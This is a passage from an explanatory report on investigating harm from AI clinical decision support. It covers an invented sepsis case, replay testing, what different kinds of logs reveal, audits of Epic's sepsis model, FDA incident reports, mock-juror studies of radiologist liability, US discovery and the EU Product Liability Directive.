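| Staffing | One doctor was covering 19 patients, and nobody had the job of watching for late results | Probably contributed |
| Judgement | The doctor didn't look for the result for almost three hours | Open |

### What the replays establish

The model returned "low risk" in 17 of 20 runs on the same notes, so it would usually give the original answer again. This 85% rate is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 95%. It applies only to this exact input and doesn't mean that 85% of similar patients would get the same answer. Bad luck also played a small part in the original result, since the model answered differently in the other three runs.

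Adding the lactate result cut the share of "low risk" answers in the replay by 75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 46 to 87, p < 0.00001). But the result didn't exist at 21:40, so the model could not have used it then. The replay is therefore much stronger evidence for changing when the software runs than for replacing the model.

Two more sets of runs would be worth the small effort. In one, investigators would add a normal lactate. If the model answered "low risk", they would know that the high value, and not just the presence of another test, had changed the answer. Normal results can also mislead a model. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive results in their cases with normal findings, their agent's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.2%. In the other set, investigators would add only the words "lactate sent, result pending". If the model then advised waiting, the hospital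 could fix much of the problem by including pending tests in the input.

The investigators' report should list the software's stated reasons separately from the causes the investigators tested. The stated reasons were the man's temperature and blood pressure. Both facts were true, and the model may well have relied on them, but investigators would have to replay the case with a lower blood pressure to check. The missing lactate, which they did test, is not among the stated reasons. If a report puts both under "why the AI said low risk", readers will probably mistake the software's explanation for the investigators' finding.

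The replays can't show whether the doctor read the advice, whether she would have watched the man more closely without it, or whether she knew that the nurse had sent a sample for lactate testing. They also can't show whether treatment at 21:58 would have saved his kidneys, which is a question for specialists.

Investigators can't have the doctor repeat her decision twenty times, but they can give the 21:40 chart to other doctors who don't know the outcome, and show the software's advice to half of them. If most of those without the advice also send him to wait, her decision looks ordinary. If only those with the advice do, the advice probably influences doctors in this situation, though that wouldn't prove it influenced her. The comparison seems worth making because, in Bao and colleagues' study, at least two of three intensive care clinicians were also wrong about 20 of the 33 patients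 whose survival or death the agent had predicted wrongly.

### Which records answer a reviewer's questions

How much of this review would have been possible depends on what the hospital kept. Each row of the table below assumes that the hospital saved only the advice and what the first column names. In the latent reasoning row, the complete log holds the input, versions, settings, screen text and responses, and the hospital can still run the model. The scored-choice row assumes the kind of log Decision2Care keeps.

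| Saved record | What information did the model have? | What did it consider? | What changed the answer? | Would the answer recur? | What did the clinician see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Only the facts it mentions | The best written evidence, though it can omit influences | Suggestions to test | Unknown | Unknown |
| Supplier's summary | Fewer facts, chosen by another model | The main points, which the hospital can't check | Weaker suggestions | Unknown | Unknown, unless the screen displayed the summary |
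| Compressed trace | Often only the most prominent facts | Often only the chosen answer | Weaker suggestions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Latent reasoning with a complete log | The exact input | No readable record | Replay can find it | Replay can measure it | The exact screen text |
| Scored choices | The patient's record at each question | Every option offered, with its probability | The step where the scores moved, which a replay should confirm | Close scores are a warning, but only replay can measure it | Unknown |
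| Bare output | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At most, the advice |

If the hospital in the invented case had a full trace that didn't mention lactate, but no saved input, investigators couldn't tell whether the result was missing or the model had overlooked it. Those faults need different remedies. A summary or compressed trace adds a third possibility, that the model discussed the lactate or noted its absence but the shortening removed it. In the latent reasoning and scored-choice rows, the saved input lets investigators determine whether the result was missing or overlooked. If the record contains only the words "low risk", they have no evidence of what went wrong.

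A full trace is the most useful record for finding out what the model considered. It might contain the sentence "No lactate available, so assume it is normal", which would lead investigators to the error. A summary could easily omit that sentence, and a model trained to be brief might never write it. Scored choices would show how sepsis ranked against pneumonia, but would reveal the assumption about lactate only if a designer had thought to ask about it. With latent reasoning or a bare output, investigators can't tell whether the model considered sepsis and rejected it or never considered it.

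Written reasoning can only suggest what changed the answer. A full trace gives investigators more leads than a short one or a summary, which saves time when a chart holds hundreds of facts. If the choices are scored at each step, a jump in the scores between steps is a good place to start. But investigators didn't need any reasoning text to find that the lactate reduced "low risk" answers from 17 in 20 to 2 in 20, so they could do the same with a latent reasoning model, though not if they had only the output.

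A trace of any length, a summary or a bare output comes from a single run, so it can't show whether the answer would recur. Two options with nearly equal scores suggest that the answer is unstable, but investigators need access to the model to measure how unstable. If the supplier has retired the model, investigators can't get either kind of replay evidence for latent reasoning and have only the input and the screen text.

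A record of how the model reasoned shows almost nothing about what the clinician saw. Doctors rarely see a reasoning trace, full or compressed, and a log of probabilities doesn't include what the software displayed. The software may have displayed a summary or just the output, but only a log of the screen can prove which.

With a complete log and a working model, a hospital could fill the same four cells in any row. Even if its fast system writes no reasoning, a hospital that has both can therefore review more of this case than one that saved only a long reasoning trace, though it still can't learn what the model considered.

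### From one case to a pattern

After investigators explain one case, they need to know whether the same harm will happen to other patients. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for this before language models were common in hospitals. Auditors first define what the system is for and what harm it could do. They map everything that could contribute to an error, gather the documents, and test the system on its past errors, on subgroups of patients and on deliberately difficult inputs. Then they plan how to reduce the risks.

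Liu and colleagues distinguish a single error from a failure mode, a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. They also count a right answer as an error if the system plainly reached it in a flawed way. Their example is software that detects skin cancer by spotting the marks surgeons draw on skin. Because a hospital usually can't change the model, they advise looking for causes the hospital can control, in the input data or in how people use the system.

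In the invented case, the hospital could find every patient in the past year who got a "low risk" answer while a lactate was pending. If there were 300 and 12 of them turned out to have sepsis, the hospital would have found a failure mode. Some faults appear only across a group of patients. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that if software gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and he doesn't have it, his case alone can't show that the software malfunctioned. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong.

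The best-known audit of this kind examined a sepsis model that Epic, a medical records software company, released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals used. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of patients, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The audit, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported a much better figure. Results at other hospitals have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

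University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of the model. When researchers used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model gave higher scores to just 53% of the patients who got sepsis. It seemed to be responding to the tests and treatments that doctors order once they already suspect sepsis. The researchers found this by comparing the times of scores and orders, without any written reasoning from the model.

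Epic's second version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. Several details of the study would matter in an incident review:

- Each health system had tuned the model on its own patients. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a reviewer can't interpret a score of 20 without knowing where it came from.
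- The model produced a new score every 15 minutes. At Emory, the area under the curve was 0.90 when each visit counted once but 0.76 when every score counted separately. A reviewer is usually judging one score at one moment, so the lower figure is more relevant.
- On Epic's advice, the researchers left out scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores varied so much. This excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

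Because of that last exclusion, the study can't show how well the model works in a case like the invented one, where the software gave its advice before the blood results were back. A hospital would have to test that on its own records.

### What device incident reports contain

National databases should reveal such patterns across hospitals, but their reports often lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports to the FDA between 2010 and 2023 about devices that use AI. The event location field was empty in every report. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Without a date, an investigator may not be able to tell which software version was running.

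The categories can mislead too. The database listed two deaths, both involving a blood glucose monitor, but both reports indicated no link to the device. In a case from January 2019, the company HeartFlow analyzed a patient's heart scan and returned a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the first result was wrong. The database lists an injury, but HeartFlow investigated the case itself, blamed a mistake by one of its analysts, and cleared the software. That may be right, but Babic and colleagues would still like somebody independent to investigate serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report.

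Report counts don't show which products are dangerous either. More than 98% of the reports in Babic and colleagues' sample came from fewer than five devices, whose makers may be more careful about reporting. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. Rates can't be calculated because nobody knows how many patients each device was used on.

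Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a system that guides surgeons during sinus operations. The system had been on the market for about three years, with seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, when its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA then received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed, and more hospitals may have been using the system by then. The standard problem codes wouldn't help much in identifying the AI's role, because the code for software faults covers both ordinary programs and AI, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains. To learn whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need to replay the operations' data with the AI features on and off.

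### What safety bodies have started to do

HSSIB has begun an inquiry into AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that ways of reporting AI-related incidents aren't yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone is spotting new risks. The inquiry will use an analysis framework made for AI systems, and HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. Decision support software may use the notes that scribes write. If a scribe leaves out a patient's confusion, a sepsis tool could give a wrong answer, and investigators would need the audio or a transcript to discover the omission.

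HSSIB's *Building a safer future for patients* argues that investigators have to examine how a hospital bought and introduced the software and how it changed people's behaviour, as well as the algorithm itself. According to Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS*, an earlier HSSIB investigation, into electronic prescribing, found that national checks on whether digital systems comply with safety standards are inadequate.

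The US patient safety organisation ECRI widened its problem-reporting network in August 2026 to cover AI errors and near misses, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can expose a fault before it hurts anyone, but only if staff notice and report them.

Someone also has to review the records. *System Safety for Health Information* (2025) examined decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where the software follows written rules. It found plenty of data about the rules but no group that actively monitored them, as well as rules that nobody owned and poor learning from earlier root cause analyses. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum" and cites the Epic sepsis model as one example.

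Hospitals can find some errors without waiting for a report. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* describes a method called retract-and-reorder, which searches audit logs for signs of a mistake. For example, a doctor who cancels an order and soon afterwards enters it for another patient probably chose the wrong patient the first time. A hospital could run a similar search every night, while the patients are still there, for "low risk" answers followed within an hour by a high lactate.

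## How the record is used in malpractice and product liability claims

A hospital can review the record of a case to prevent similar injuries. If the patient sues, their lawyers get to read the same record, and the court can use it to decide who has to pay for the injury.

### When following or overriding advice is negligent

In a US malpractice claim, the patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and fell below the professional standard, and that this caused an injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances, and expert witnesses usually tell the jury what that was. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists similar elements for radiologists in Romania: harm, a causal link and fault.

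Courts have not settled on a separate standard for AI advice. Neither following the software nor overriding it determines by itself whether a doctor was negligent. In the invented sepsis case, the jury would have to decide whether a competent emergency doctor would have relied on "low risk of sepsis" for a feverish 67-year-old whose blood results weren't back. The doctor's defence would be stronger because the screen didn't mention a pending test, but weaker because she didn't look for the result for almost three hours.

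The record is used the same way when a clinician overrides a warning. Suppose the clinician in the amoxicillin example clicks "Keep" because a specialist has ruled out the child's allergy, and the child then has a severe reaction. If she recorded that reason, she has good evidence that a careful doctor could have made the same choice. If the log contains only a click one second after the warning appeared, the family's lawyer will want to use it as evidence that she didn't consider the warning.

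The patient can also sue the hospital. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can be negligent itself, for instance by installing software without testing it. In the sepsis case, the patient could argue that the hospital assigned nobody to watch for late results.

Claims against the maker typically allege a defective design, an inadequate warning or a false description of the product. These claims face several obstacles in the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product". The maker of a medical device can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, and federal law blocks many state claims over devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that causation is hard to establish when nobody can follow the system's decision. A complete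 log makes causation easier to establish because an expert can replay the case.

### Why there are so few court decisions

The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* is one of the few appeal decisions on medical software. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, visited a clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran a battery of tests, and HeartWise's software labelled each result normal or abnormal according to written protocols. It labelled his heart ultrasound normal, but he died that October of a congenital heart condition.

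The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. One of the family's experts had testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic, not HeartWise, was at fault for using it on Sampson. The family also hadn't alleged in its complaint that HeartWise designed the programme badly. But the court let a fraud claim go ahead because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on HeartWise's descriptions of its programme. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors for procedural reasons.

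*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) says the developer in the case escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. This summary omits the fraud claim, which matters to any supplier whose brochure promises more than its software can do. The article also quotes Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis. He thinks US courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, but he was speaking of AI in general, and the article gives no medical ruling that supports him.

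The Sampson case also shows how hard it is to reconstruct an input from memory. One of the doctors testified that he believed the clinic had sent HeartWise the ultrasound measurements but not the images, and that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died. An input log would have shown what the software received. The case was still in court nearly eight years after the visit.

Rulings on newer AI are scarce partly because most malpractice claims settle privately or take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. New technology also takes time to reach court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first involving CT after eight years and the first involving MRI after four. Clinics began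 using language models for advice only recently, so the first important rulings may not come for some time.

### What mock jurors blame radiologists for

With so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Bernstein and colleagues published one such experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes how more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes. These are the results for the brain bleed:

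| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found was therefore worse off than one who had used no AI. This resembles an older problem in radiology, which is that jurors find it hard to believe a trained specialist could reasonably have missed an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out. The AI points out the abnormality before the radiologist misses it, and according to *Radiologist burnout* some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images.

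The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls clear that actually contain the problem. When the AI has flagged a scan and the radiologist disagrees, the more useful figure is the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI catches 27 of them but also flags 97 of the 970 scans without one. Of its 124 flags, 97 (78%) are false alarms. A radiologist who dismissed a flag would usually be right, which most jurors wouldn't guess from hearing that the AI catches 90% of bleeds. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said jurors who knew the error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. A hospital can calculate that rate for its own patients only if it has logged the AI's flags and what the scans turned out to show.

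#### Reading the scan before and after the flag

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects malpractice risk. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published the study in Nature Health in March 2026, and the counts here come from the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read about a case in which an AI correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan but the radiologist reported none, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage after receiving a blood-thinning drug. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other she read it first without the AI and then again with it.

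Jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist did one reading (106 of 142 cases, 75%) than when the radiologist did two (74 of 140, 53%). The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33. Penn State describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the counts work out to 41%.

As the preprint acknowledges, the experiment can't separate the benefit of looking twice from the benefit of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. The distinction affects how much time the radiologist spends. If a second look takes 45 seconds, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would spend an extra 45 minutes looking at every scan twice. But the software could withhold its flag until she has recorded her own answer, and she could look again only when the two disagree. If they disagree on one scan in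 ten, the second looks would take four and a half minutes a day. The patient in the experiment would have had a second look under either arrangement, because the AI and the radiologist disagreed.

A radiologist must be able to prove that she read the scan before she saw the system's flag. The log should record when she gave her first answer and when the flag appeared on her screen. If it shows that she spent four seconds on the first reading, it may hurt her defense more than it helps.

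#### What the experiments leave out

The participants read short written accounts and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with one another. In the Nature Health study, the participants decided only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, not whether her mistake caused the injury or how much the patient should receive. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too. Both experiments concern missed findings, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful treatment.

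Neither study gave jurors a reasoning trace. They are decent evidence that a flag in the record makes a missed diagnosis harder to defend, but they don't show how a jury would react to 2,000 tokens of a model's reasoning.

If real juries behave like these, the law will encourage doctors to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong are too severe, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. Automation bias pushes doctors in the same direction, so a hospital that relies on them to catch the software's mistakes has reason to worry.

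### What a patient can obtain in a US lawsuit

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other in a process called discovery. The federal rules limit discovery to material proportionate to the needs of the case. State courts, which hear most malpractice claims, have broadly similar rules. The patient's lawyers can also question witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence from a company that isn't a party to the case.

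Hospitals have already had to hand over the access logs of medical record systems, for example in the New York case Vargas v. Lee (2019). Courts have had little occasion to consider reasoning traces, but the rules for other electronic records suggest the following:

| Record | Can the patient usually get it? | What it could show in the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Yes | The doctor first opened the lactate result at 00:55 |
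| Screen text and clicks | Yes, if the hospital saved them | The advice didn't mention a pending test |
| Model input, settings and version | Probably | The model had no lactate, and an expert can replay the case |
| Reasoning trace that the hospital stored | Probably | Whether the model noted the missing result |
| Reasoning that only the supplier can read | Perhaps, by subpoena, if it still exists | The same, subject to the supplier's claim to a trade secret |
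| Internal review of the incident | Often not | What the reviewers concluded |

Most states have a peer review privilege, which lets clinicians discuss a colleague's work frankly without the patient's lawyer reading the discussion. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects analyses that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organisation. State rules vary a lot. Florida's constitution, for instance, gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents.

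These privileges generally cover the review but not the original records used in it, so a hospital can't protect an existing audit log by giving a copy to its review committee. The status of replays is less clear, but the results may well be privileged if the committee ran them. The patient's expert can still ask for the saved input and access to the same model to rerun the comparison. A hospital that wants the jury to see favourable replays would be wise to have its own expert run them separately from the protected review.

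A hospital has to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses irreplaceable electronic evidence, a federal court can order measures to offset the disadvantage to the patient. The court must find that the hospital meant to deprive the patient of the evidence before it can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the hospital. Some state courts treat the loss of evidence more strictly.

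### Does keeping traces help or harm the defence?

A defence lawyer has good reasons to dislike reasoning traces. Suppose the model's trace in the sepsis case included "Sepsis is possible, but no lactate is available" before the software displayed "low risk". The doctor never saw that sentence, but the patient's lawyer could present it as proof that the hospital had a warning and ignored it. The mock-jury results suggest that such a warning would be damaging. The trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its output, and jurors may still trust it because it reads fluently. A longer trace gives the patient's lawyer more text to search for an awkward remark.

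However, a hospital without records has to rely on what its staff remember years later, and a jury may imagine that the gap hides something worse than the truth. In the same case, a full record would show that the doctor saw no mention of a missing test and that the software did not run again when the result arrived. Her lawyer could use both facts to direct the claim at the hospital or the supplier. The hospital might then use them to recover money from the supplier if the software was to blame rather than the hospital's own settings.

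Most of these benefits come from the input, the screen text and the clicks, so even a hospital that cares only about winning lawsuits has a strong reason to keep those records. The case for keeping traces is less clear. A trace helps when the reasoning was sound but hurts the defence when the trace contains a warning that the screen left out. A hospital worried about the second situation would do better to change the screen to show such warnings, since patients need them too.

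Whatever its policy on keeping reasoning traces, a hospital should set it before anyone is hurt and apply it to every case. A hospital can easily explain to a judge why it routinely deletes traces after a fixed period, but not why it kept only the ones that look favourable. If a trace is used in court, the side relying on it should also present replays, in which the system is run again on the same inputs.

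### The EU's new product liability rules

A missing record will soon cost suppliers much more under European law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a software update that substantially modifies them can bring them under the new one.

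The directive creates strict liability, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product meant to prevent harm, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. The explanatory paragraphs in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text prepared for adoption, give a smoke alarm as an example. A sepsis alarm that fails to go off seems a close parallel.

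Several rules matter for decision support:

- Software is a product, whether it runs on the hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.
- A company that supplies a defective component, such as the underlying language model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.
- The maker's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because somebody else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake.
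- A contract can't exclude or limit that liability.

A licence like HeartWise's, which left medical decisions to doctors, would therefore give a maker much less protection from such a claim in Europe.

A hospital that builds its own sepsis model may well be liable under the directive as the model's manufacturer, even though the AI Act's logging duties usually won't apply to that model. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its explanatory paragraphs extend to products made for publicly funded services.

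#### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. It can also require the maker to make the evidence easy to understand. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that patients in many member states have never had such access before.

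The explanatory paragraphs allow a court to order new documents that compile or classify existing evidence. A supplier that can decrypt a hidden reasoning trace might therefore have to produce it with a readable guide. It's less clear that a court could use this rule to order a replay, since a replay would create new evidence.

The patient benefits from a presumption in several situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
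|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
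| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The explanatory paragraphs mention machine learning as a reason why proof may be excessively difficult, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show this difficulty. They also treat a product without legally required logging as breaking a safety rule. This will matter more from August 2028, when the AI Act's logging duty starts for AI in medical devices.

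#### A maker with no usable record

Suppose the man in the sepsis case was treated in an EU country in 2027, using software first sold that January. He has the hospital's chart, a copy of the screen that read "low risk", and an expert who thinks earlier treatment would probably have saved his kidneys. That should make his claim plausible, so he asks the court to order disclosure of what the model received and how it reached its answer.

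If the maker has those records and withholds them, the court presumes that the software was defective. If the maker never kept them, the outcome is less certain, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal and the maker could argue that it has met that duty. The man can then argue that the missing record makes proof excessively difficult, so he needs to show only that a defect and a causal link are likely. His screen copy, the laboratory's time stamps and his expert may be enough to show that.

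The maker would then have to rebut the presumption with almost no evidence. It couldn't show whether the model received the patient's correct temperature or rerun the case. It might blame the hospital for not sending the lactate result, but that would not reduce what the maker owes the patient if its product was also defective.

The maker of a model that reasons without words is in a similar position, unless the maker saved enough data to replay the case and offer the results in its defence. The record won't always favour the maker. Here it would show that the software didn't run again when the lactate result arrived, which a court might well call a defect.

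If the hospital, rather than the maker, holds the log, the directive's disclosure rule may not cover it, because the hospital isn't the defendant. The patient would have to rely on national rules for accessing records or obtaining evidence from third parties.

#### Differences between countries

All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve countries had draft laws. Finland and Sweden were proposing less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for patients there to use that presumption. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that wording.

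National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that Europe needs less regulation.

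### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation in the United States, wants legislators to settle who pays when clinical AI harms patients. Its framework, published in October 2026, divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), which are contract terms that make one party cover another's losses.

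The AMA went further in November, Bettelheim reports, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a product that causes a harmful error, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible.

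The paper's best argument is that an AI system can make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check what data the system received. That is almost exactly what happened in the sepsis case. It seems unfair to blame a doctor for missing a gap that the software concealed.

But the proposal fits poorly with another AMA policy, adopted in June, that AI should assist physicians and stay under their oversight. If doctors want the final say, it's hard to see why they should escape liability whenever they use a product as intended, since that could include accepting advice that a competent colleague would have rejected. A narrower protection, for errors that the physician had no reasonable way to detect, would fit both policies better. Doctors disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey that *Radiologist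 burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The industry responses that Bettelheim reports concern monitoring and regulation, so they don't directly address the liability proposal. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because the systems' opacity makes flaws hard for hospitals to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

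Any of these arrangements would need good records. A physician who claimed the AMA's protection would have to show that she used the product as intended, and a hospital could dispute that by producing the warning she dismissed. If a vendor blamed incomplete data, somebody would have to show what data the model received.
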